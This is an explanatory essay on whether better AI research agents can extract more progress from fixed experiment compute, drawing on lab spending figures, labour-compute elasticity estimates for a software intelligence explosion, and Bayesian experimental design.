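# Whether smarter research agents can extract more progress from fixed experiment compute

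## What does it mean to get more progress from the same experiment compute?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) advances mainly by experiment. Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a change to a model will improve it, so they train one version with the change and one without, and compare the two. Each comparison occupies specialised chips for hours, days or weeks. These chips are expensive and scarce, which limits how many ideas a laboratory can test. How much the laboratory learns from its tests also depends on the people, or now the AI systems, that choose and design them.

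As AI systems take over research work, it is becoming urgent to know how far skill can make up for hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems that improve their own software could compress years of progress into months. It lists compute, the hardware capacity needed for experiments, among the frictions that might prevent this, and finds the evidence on it mixed. If better researchers can get much more progress from each chip, compute limits progress less than the number of chips suggests.

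### How researchers test an idea

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a computer feeds the model batches of data, measures the error of its predictions, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The measure of error is called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39. Raising that probability to one half lowers the loss to 0.69.

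Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters would speed up learning. The researcher codes the rule and trains a small model with it, then compares it with a baseline model trained with the old rule on the same data and compute. Because training starts from random parameter values, the new rule may give a lower loss by luck, so a careful researcher repeats the comparison from other starting values.

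Then the researcher scales up. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a trial at a tenth of both costs about a hundredth as much as the full run. That makes small trials attractive, but nobody wants a rule that helps only small models. The usual remedy is to train at several sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula for the loss as a function of model size, data or compute. A common form is

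L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are numbers fitted to the trial runs. The researcher fits one curve for the old rule and one for the new, and extends both to frontier scale, the size of the largest training runs of the day. If the new curve still lies lower there, the team may adopt the change for its next large model. The two curves also put a price on the idea: the gain is the compute that the new recipe saves in reaching the same loss.

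### Experiment compute and its share of budgets

Experiment compute is the hardware time that such trials use. It excludes the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, and inference, which computes answers for users. It also excludes the compute used to run research agents, which are AI systems that plan, code, run and interpret experiments over many steps with little human help.

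These are accounting categories, and the same chips can often do all of these jobs. In its IPO prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads". While chips are running an agent that is deliberating about experiments, they can't run the experiments themselves. If a laboratory gives a share s of its research chips to agents, and progress is proportional to the compute left over, the agents must multiply the yield of the remaining experiments by 1/(1 − s) to break even. That factor is 1.11 if agents use a tenth of the chips and 2 if they use half.

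The best public estimate of how a frontier company divides its compute is for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread in the accounts over "multiple years". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumed this meant two years, doubled the research figure, and estimated total research and development (R&D) compute at about $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the released models cost about $500 million, a tenth of that total.

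The spending figures behind the one-tenth estimate come from documents that investors received in September 2024, so the last quarter is projected. The two-year assumption matters little, since one year would put the final runs at about 12% of R&D compute and three years at about 8%. The cost of the runs is much less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives almost $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so it is fairly safe to say that final runs took a minority of the money.

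Two smaller Chinese companies show the same pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai to estimate that final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of their R&D compute spending, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough guess about one video model. In each case, the rest of the spending includes experiments, generating synthetic training data, and training models that the companies never released. About $4.5 billion is therefore an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on experiment compute in 2024, and no outsider knows how much lower the true figure is. Denain and Wu add that spending overstates the computing done in research, because chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run, as they do between trials, during debugging and after failed jobs.

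Salaries are the other large research cost. Epoch AI compiled these figures for 2025, with Anthropic's taken from press reports and the others from listing documents:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | Staff | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn (42%) | $2.7bn (28%) | at most $2.9bn (30%), including other costs | $9.7bn |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m (45%) | $38m (12%) | $48m (15%) | $314m |
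| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m (59%) | $9m (3%) | $72m (23%) | $312m |

Anthropic's prospectus has since corrected Epoch AI's figures for the company. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives $7.33 billion for all compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Epoch AI's compute total of $6.8 billion was close, but its figure for all other expenses was little more than half the actual amount. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill went to training, research and internal use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose the split among those three, so spending on experiments can't be separated from spending on research agents.

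OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026. Zitron (2026) broke the story in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and says the Financial Times verified the documents. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, a main supplier of OpenAI's computing. The Microsoft payments are roughly in line with an earlier projection, cited by Epoch AI, of about $9 billion in R&D compute for 2025. Spending on research compute grew even though Epoch AI judged that the final training run of GPT-5, released that year, took less compute than GPT-4.5's.

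Better accounting of R&D spending would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute as a percentage of all their R&D spending, which should rise as machines replace salaried staff. On its own, that percentage would combine the agents' compute with the compute for the experiments they design. Chan and colleagues ask for a more useful breakdown into human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems as researchers.

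### A simple identity

A laboratory's progress per unit of experiment compute breaks down into three factors:

progress per unit of compute = (runs per unit of compute) × (hit rate) × (gain per hit)

The hit rate is the share of experiments that yield a usable improvement or a decisive answer. The equation is true by definition, because the number of runs and the number of hits cancel out, so it makes no prediction. It is useful because anyone who claims that skill saves compute must then name the factor that skill would raise.

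Gains need a suitable unit. Savings in compute multiply, so it is convenient to measure them in logarithms, which add; for small savings, one log point is about 1% less compute for the same loss. Take two imaginary laboratories with a million chip-hours each, where the second is better by a factor of 1.5 on every count:

| | Ordinary laboratory | Skilled laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a run | 10,000 chip-hours | 6,667 chip-hours |
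| Runs | 100 | 150 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 15% |
| Hits | 10 | 22.5 |
| Gain per hit | 2 log points | 3 log points |
| Total progress | 20 log points | 67.5 log points |

The ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. The ordinary laboratory's new recipe reaches a given loss with 82% of the old compute, and the skilled laboratory's with 51%. Each advantage is modest on its own. A researcher whose ideas succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%, for example, might not stand out among colleagues.

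Skill could affect the terms of the identity in four ways. Better selection of experiments raises the hit rate, the gain per hit, or both. This includes research taste, the skill of judging before a run which experiment or direction will succeed. Smaller runs let the same budget cover more trials. Better extrapolation keeps those small trials informative, so that improvements found at small scale also hold at large scale. Avoiding waste, such as crashed jobs or a bug that voids a comparison, lets more of the compute produce usable results.

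Raising one factor often lowers another, but multiplying them assumes that it doesn't. Halving the compute per run doubles the number of runs, but if a third of the apparent hits then fail at full scale, the net gain is 1.33 rather than 2. Similarly, a team that tests only safe refinements will have a good hit rate but small gains. Hits can also overlap, as when two changes fix the same defect and together save little more than either alone. The figure of 3.4 illustrates compounding, and nobody has measured these factors precisely in a real laboratory.

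Oly Sourbut, who writes on exploration in AI and science, divides research by ability instead of by outcome. Throughput is the volume of experiments and data. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight a researcher draws from a given result. Exploration quality is how well a researcher chooses informative experiments, which depends on taste and explicit planning. People often merge these last two skills under the name "sample efficiency". In the identity, extrapolation depends mostly on modelling efficiency, and selection depends mostly on exploration quality.

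Sourbut's scheme also accounts for time, which the identity leaves out. Researchers acquire taste largely by running experiments, and that taste becomes outdated as the field changes. A trial that produces no improvement may still help them choose the next fifty better, so counting only immediate improvements would undervalue it.

### More researchers or better ones

"More research labour" can mean more researchers or more capable ones, and with compute fixed the two may have different effects. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A million copies of an average researcher, with enough compute for 100 trials, could produce a million proposals, but 999,900 of them would go untested. If the copies can't tell good proposals from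 bad, the 100 they test will succeed at the same average rate as a single copy's proposals would.

The extra labour still helps. Copies can check code for bugs before a run starts, watch for runs that are going wrong, and study old results more thoroughly than any human team has time to. If their judgement is even slightly better than chance, picking the best 100 of a million proposed experiments also beats taking the first 100. However, copies of one system probably share its blind spots, so a million votes may carry much less information than a million independent opinions. One excellent researcher would choose better experiments but have far too few hours to supervise them all. An estimate of how well labour replaces compute can't distinguish these cases if it only counts researchers and treats them all as equal.

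### The question in testable form

The question is how much the value of a unit of experiment compute depends on who designs the experiments. A direct test would give several designers the same starting code, chips and goal, let each use the compute allotment as they see fit, and then measure at a larger scale how much compute their best recipes save. The ratio between two designers' savings, in log points, measures the difference between them at that budget, and it may change with a larger one.

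*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes something close to this. It notes that the one attempt to estimate the trade-off between labour and experiment compute was inconclusive, and suggests that laboratories give teams randomised amounts of each. Cheaper versions would use AI labour in place of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. All of these vary the quantity of labour. To learn how skill affects progress, a laboratory would have to keep that quantity fixed and change who designs the experiments. This is awkward with people but fairly easy with AI agents, since one model can replace another under identical conditions.

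Luck complicates the measurement. Over 100 trials, a designer with a 10% hit rate expects 10 hits and one with a 15% rate expects 15, but chance alone can move that difference by about five hits either way. A single contest of that size could easily rank the worse designer first. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes about 400 trials each, far more than in most contests researchers have run.

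## Can research labour stand in for compute?

Until laboratories run contests of that size, most estimates of how far labour can replace experiment compute come from economics. Economists describe the trade-off between two inputs with a standard formula. Let K stand for experiment compute, L for research labour and Y for the pace of software progress, and set all three to 1 at today's level. Then

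Y = (a·K^p + (1 − a)·L^p)^(1/p)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters today compared with labour. If a is 0.5, 1% more compute alone makes progress about 0.5% faster. The exponent p reflects how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − p). If the elasticity is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher.

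When p is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes K^a · L^(1−a). Labour can then always make up for missing compute, although each further step takes more of it. When p is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarcer input limits output. To find the limit, keep K at 1 and let L grow for ever. L^p shrinks to zero, which leaves

maximum pace = a^(1/p)

With a = 0.5 and p = −0.2, the maximum pace is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. With p = −0.4, it is about 5.7 times today's. The table gives the pace at several amounts of labour, with compute fixed and a = 0.5.

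| p | Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends on *a*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output, so its budget gives an estimate of *a*. Z.ai's spending on R&D compute and staff in the first half of 2025 would put *a* near 0.7, though this is a rough guess because the figures include final training runs and staff who do no research. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 6 when *p* is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.4 when *p* is −0.4.

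### The bottleneck argument

Some people expect compute to hold back AI progress because researchers need it to run experiments. They argue that researchers can improve the design of their experiments only up to a point, after which adding more researchers just makes the wait for chips longer. As the easy improvements run out, each new one takes more experiments, so progress would slow down if the number of chips stayed fixed. If they are right, this is the best reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress driven by better software alone.

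Epoch AI made the argument with numbers, which Tom Davidson reports and tries to answer in a research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. As an example from elsewhere in the economy, it cited Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI thought a value that low would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to p = −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4, and implies a ceiling of 5 or 6 times today's pace. He understands that economic estimates of p range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from just under 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

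All of these figures describe other kinds of production. Replacing machines with workers when wages fall is very different from replacing ten training runs with one well-designed run. The manufacturing estimate shows that low elasticities are common, and it is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI research.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson's first objection in the Forethought note is that the studies behind the estimates typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The table above supports this objection. When labour doubles, every value of p from 0 to −1 gives a pace between 1.33 and 1.41, but when labour grows a millionfold, the same values give anything from 2 to 1,000. A measurement error too small to notice when labour doubles would therefore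 make the prediction for a millionfold increase badly wrong.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, perhaps because, as the economist Charles Jones has suggested, firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. This is speculative, since finding new research methods may itself require experiments. Davidson also offers a toy example in which unlimited AI minds do the arithmetic of a training run in their heads and need no experiment compute. The example shows that fixed experiment compute would put no ceiling on progress if research labour were unlimited, but those minds would also run on chips, and would need far more of them than the training run would.

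A stronger objection is that these studies measure the number of workers but not their ability. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. With p = −0.4 and a = 0.5, no amount of extra labour could produce that, because the maximum speed-up is 5.7 times.

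Eight guesses are weak evidence of how much researchers differ, but the mismatch exposes a problem with the formula. A researcher with twice the hit rate gets as much out of one chip-hour as an ordinary researcher gets out of two, so skill should multiply K as well as L. If it multiplies both by the same factor, the pace rises by that factor too, and the ceiling rises with it. The ceilings in the table therefore apply to adding more researchers of the same quality. They would apply to better researchers only if skill just made the same work faster.

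Davidson next argues that as algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given capability. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, which are close in size to the largest training runs and grow with them. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. Davidson also points out that for ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. On this argument, algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were the bottleneck, and it hasn't. This is good evidence against a strict limit, though the number of researchers also grew in those years, which could have made up for part of the loss.

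He adds that a laboratory can choose among several routes to progress. It might improve its models through better training data, or through the software that surrounds a finished model, and it needs only one route that avoids the compute limit. The formula instead assumes that the scarcest input can hold back progress.

Davidson concludes that p is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on discussions with AI researchers and on what abundant labour could do, such as run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, optimise every part of the system and come up with much better ideas. Because he derives p from his judgement about the ceiling, the formula adds no further support for it. He also suggests that within this range the choice of p makes little difference until labour has grown about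 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the difference, since with 1,000 times the labour the table already shows 10 times today's pace for p = −0.2 and 32 times for p = 0. Overall, he puts the chance that software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10% to 40%.

### The test of history

The history of AI research is a further test of the formula. The compute available for AI experiments has grown around 100-million-fold since 2012, when the neural network AlexNet transformed image recognition. Labour at the frontier has grown perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, so the ratio of compute to labour has risen at least 10,000-fold. If the elasticity were well below 1, one of the inputs should have been nearly worthless at some point in that period.

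Suppose p is −0.4 and compute and labour matter equally today. In 2012, when the ratio of compute to labour was 10,000 times lower, compute would have had 97.5% of the influence on progress and labour 2.5%. Doubling the number of researchers would then have sped up progress by less than 2%, which is hard to believe. A low elasticity also implies that laboratories should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, but they seem to have done the opposite.

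Davidson accepts this as a strong objection to a formula that uses raw compute with p well below zero. But he thinks a different version survives, in which K is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. If such an experiment takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run, that number is

E = 100 × total compute ÷ compute of the largest training run

Both quantities on the right have grown enormously, so E has changed little and may have fallen slightly. Davidson guesses that labour, adjusted for falling average quality and duplicated effort, has grown about tenfold over a decade. If p is −0.4 and the inputs matter equally now, labour had about 70% of the influence a decade ago, which is plausible. This version also explains why laboratories keep buying more chips, since they need them just to keep E constant.

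A thought experiment also counts against Davidson's near-frontier version of the formula. Suppose a laboratory has today's chips, but its researchers think at a tenth of human speed. They couldn't write code fast enough to run all the experiments their chips already allow, so this version implies that more compute would be almost useless to them. Yet they could surely use it to run automated searches, or to run every test at full size and skip the careful planning. Davidson considers this probably the strongest argument against his near-frontier version.

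### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate the elasticity for AI research from data. They collected figures on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The main analysis uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

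The method infers the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. If a company minimises the cost of its research, then

ln(K/L) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The price of computation fell sharply relative to wages during those years. The more companies responded by increasing compute per employee, the more easily one input can substitute for the other. This first specification gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour could replace compute without limit.

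The second specification replaces compute with near-frontier experiments and gives the opposite result. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, and a company increases its compute per researcher a hundredfold. In logarithms, compute per researcher rose twice as much as the price fell, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training runs also grew a hundredfold. A frontier experiment then needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company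 still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0.

Whitfill and Wu derive what each result would mean for a software intelligence explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible when the returns to research effort are high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Earlier studies don't settle whether the returns are that high. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires that better algorithms make further proportional improvements easier to find. In that case, a constant team of humans could cause an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

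They repeated the analysis in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
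| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses the worry that something else, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, pushed up both wages and the use of compute. It uses only the variation in wages that local pay levels can predict. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the adjusted price of compute gives an elasticity of 0.89, which is below 1. That restores a ceiling in principle, though with equal weights it would be about 325 times today's pace, too high to matter for a long time. Measuring prices differently can therefore move the first estimate from strong substitution to slight complementarity.

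The weakest data are on research compute, which nobody outside the companies observes. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs took only a tenth of its R&D compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio. An error in the ratio doesn't affect the elasticity estimates if the true ratio was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time.

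The assumption is a particular problem for the second specification. As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, if research compute is always a third of training compute, each company's number of frontier experiments never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation. That leaves only the relationship between headcount and prices to identify the elasticity. The headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and don't separate researchers from sales and operations staff.

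The wage data are better for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, which have financial statements. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu pieced wages together from job postings and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company was using, and their model treats all researchers as equal.

Neither specification is clearly right. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes its estimate, which shouldn't happen if the specification is correct. The second relies on x, the factor by which researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If a run at a thousandth of frontier scale is good enough, x is 1,000, and a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant x has no effect on the estimated elasticity. But if better researchers can raise x, they can run more useful experiments on the same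 chips. The pessimistic result therefore assumes that nobody gets better at learning from small runs, which is one of the main ways skill could save compute. That assumption would be correct if the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only in large runs.

### Where opinion stands in 2026

AI systems have since begun to do much of the research work, so laboratories are now adding labour faster than hiring would allow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects self-reported estimates of the effect. Technical workers surveyed in early 2026 reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's researchers reported a gain of about fourfold from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, but the paper describes that figure as very likely too high.

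These speed-ups apply to labour, and the formula predicts a smaller effect on progress. With p = −0.2 and fixed compute, four times the labour makes progress 1.9 times faster if the inputs have equal weight, and about 1.5 times faster if compute has a weight of 0.7. The economists reach a similar conclusion from a different calculation, in which progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by 15%. A fourfold gain spread over the 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026 is only 9% per point, even if all of it reaches research output. They add that the effect per point is probably rising.

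How laboratories divide their chips also indicates how much they value research labour. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company evidently judged that more labour was worth giving up some experiments. But OpenAI reported only the growth, and the share may still be small if it started out tiny.

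Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed because they don't know which of Whitfill and Wu's specifications is right. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at frontier scale. But researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and further research might improve their methods. Laboratories could also use approaches that need less compute, or look for improvements they can work out without experiments.

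*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists compute among the best reasons to doubt a self-sustaining acceleration. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists who wrote it, discussed the paper in a later note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They write that they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also co-wrote the estimate near zero, so his view suggests that the estimate isn't conclusive.

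Some forecasts leave out limits on experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated the feedback between AI progress and AI research 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and got an explosion in 49% of the runs. Compute in that model means only the chips that run AI researchers. The model's elasticity, which has a central value of 0.61, describes how one research task replaces another and how AI labour replaces human labour, not how labour replaces experiment compute. Learning its true value would remove just 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Tadepalli says the model doesn't cover limits on experiment compute, so 49% is too high if experiments are a bottleneck.

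### Measuring the elasticity directly

Controlled experiments could settle much of this. The economists propose randomising budgets of labour and compute. Laboratories could also take algorithms that researchers developed on small budgets and test how well they work in much larger training runs. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials of their own, but in September 2026 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed only their regression as existing evidence on the elasticity.

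The size of the changes matters a great deal in such a trial. The economists' cheapest proposal, a survey asking managers about doubling their researchers or compute, would help to estimate a. If a is 0.7 and p is −0.2, doubling the compute makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the researchers makes it 1.2 times as fast. But the survey would be almost no help in estimating p. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.40 times as fast if p is −0.2 and 1.38 times as fast if p is −0.4, a difference no manager can judge.

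With a hundred times the labour, the two predictions are 6.0 and 3.9, far enough apart for a trial to distinguish. A laboratory can't add that much labour by hiring people, but it can by running more agents. It would have to keep the experiment budget fixed and judge the results at a larger scale, as in a test of skill. Otherwise the trial would again leave open whether small experiments are good enough, which is the assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two answers.

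## What is the most that better choice of experiments can gain?

Whitfill and Wu's regressions treat every experiment as equally useful, but some experiments are far more useful than others. Since the 1950s, statisticians have developed ways to judge an experiment before running it. Their work also establishes limits on how much a laboratory can gain by choosing its experiments well.

### The hit-rate ceiling

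Suppose a laboratory has a list of 100 ideas, of which 5 are good, and enough compute for 20 runs, each testing one idea. If it picks ideas at random, it finds one good idea on average, and about a third of the time it finds none. If it knew which ideas were good, it would find all 5 in 5 runs. Perfect choice therefore yields 5 times as many good ideas from the same compute, or 20 times as many per run.

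A run that tests one idea can't find more than one good idea, so the ceiling on finds per run is 1 divided by the base hit rate. The stock of good ideas limits the total. With N ideas, n runs and a base hit rate of h,

gain in total finds ≤ the smaller of 1/h and N/n

In the example, 1/h is 20 and N/n is 5, so the laboratory runs out of good ideas long before it reaches the per-run ceiling. With a budget of 3 runs, choosing perfectly would find 20 times as much as choosing at random.

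Better choice of experiments can gain a lot only where most ideas fail. If a tenth of a laboratory's experiments succeed, better choice can multiply its successes per run by at most 10, and if half succeed, by at most 2. This also limits how much compute is worth using to make the choice. If a share h of experiments already succeed and agents take more than 1 − h of the research chips, even perfect choice can't make up for the experiments they displace.

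Imperfect judgement can still capture much of the gain. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 4 good ideas and 19 bad ones from the list of 100, and 20 runs drawn from those 23 would find about 3.5 of the 5 good ideas, compared with 1 if the runs were chosen at random. But only about 17% of runs would test a good idea, up from 5%, so a laboratory with very few runs would still find far fewer good ideas than it could with perfect judgement.

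These calculations treat all good ideas as equally valuable. If one of the 5 instead saves 10 log points of compute and the other 4 save 1 each, a random run gains 0.14 points on average, while a perfect chooser's first run gains 10, or 71 times as much. Over 20 runs the advantage falls to 5 times, because both totals come from the same stock of ideas.

### What a result is worth

A laboratory runs an experiment to make a better decision afterwards. The expected improvement is the value of information:

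value of an experiment = average, over its possible results, of the payoff from the best decision given each result − payoff from the best decision without the experiment

*Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) used this idea to unify the many rules statisticians had proposed for designing experiments. The experimenter states the experiment's purpose, assigns a payoff to each outcome, and picks the design with the highest expected payoff. The paper credits the argument to Raiffa and Schlaifer and to the statistician Dennis Lindley.

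For example, suppose a change to a training recipe has a 30% chance of saving 10 log points of compute and a 70% chance of wasting 5. Adopting it untested would lose half a point on average, so without a test the laboratory should leave it out. With a perfectly accurate test, the laboratory would adopt the change only if it works, and gain 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average. No test of this change, however well designed, can gain more than those 3 points on average.

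A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 1.7 points on average. It has a 24% chance of correctly approving a good change, which gains 10 points, and a 14% chance of wrongly approving a bad one, which loses 5, and 0.24 × 10 − 0.14 × 5 = 1.7. A test that is right 52% of the time is worth nothing, because adopting the change would lose points on average even after a positive result, so the laboratory would leave it out whatever the result.

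### Scoring an experiment before it is run

Researchers often can't say in advance which decision an experiment will affect. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) offered a way to compare experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon invented for communication. The entropy of a list of hypotheses with probabilities p is the sum of −p·log₂(p), in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a hypothesis known to be true has 0.

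The expected information gain of an experiment is the amount by which its result should reduce this entropy on average. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review the methods that choose experiments this way. The experimenter needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the hypotheses before the experiment, and a model that predicts the results under each hypothesis. The score is then

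expected information gain = average of log₂[p(result if the hypothesis is true) ÷ p(result overall)]

Suppose training runs keep crashing and a researcher suspects four components, A, B, C and D, equally. Exactly one of them is to blame. To score the experiment "remove A and train again", the researcher would

1. draw a culprit at random from the prior, say C;
2. predict the result, which is that the run still crashes;
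3. divide the probability of that result if C is to blame, which is 1, by its overall probability, which is ¾, and take the logarithm to get 0.42 bits;
4. repeat this for many draws and average the answers.

When the draw is A, the run stops crashing. That result has an overall probability of ¼, so the logarithm is 2 bits. The average over all four suspects is 0.81 bits. Removing A and B together is a better experiment, scoring 1 bit, because either result rules out half the suspects. The researcher runs it, updates the probabilities and scores the next set of options. Bayesian optimisation, a common method for tuning the settings of a training run, is a special case of this loop.

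A yes-or-no run gives the most information when its chance of success is 50%. A random pick from the list of 100 ideas has a 5% chance and gives 0.29 bits. A perfect chooser's runs give no information, because the laboratory already knew they would succeed. To reach the hit-rate ceiling, a researcher must therefore know beforehand which 5 of the 100 ideas will succeed. There are about 75 million ways to pick 5 ideas from 100, so this knowledge amounts to 26 bits, which must come from theory, earlier experiments or experience.

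### How many runs an answer takes

A run that returns only yes or no provides at most 1 bit of information. Identifying the right option among 1,024 equally likely ones takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, so it takes at least 10 such runs on average. A researcher who starts with no idea which option is right can't lower this number by being smarter.

The limit is reachable if each run can split the remaining options in half. Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest learning rate at which a model still trains without breaking down. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. There are 1,023 settings to try, ordered from lowest to highest, and 1,024 possible answers, since every setting might fail. The researcher tests the middle setting, discards the half of the range that the result rules out, repeats this on what remains, and has the answer after 10 runs. A plan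 fixed in advance would have to include all 1,023 settings to be sure of finding it. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) uses an example of this kind to show how large the advantage of adapting to results can be.

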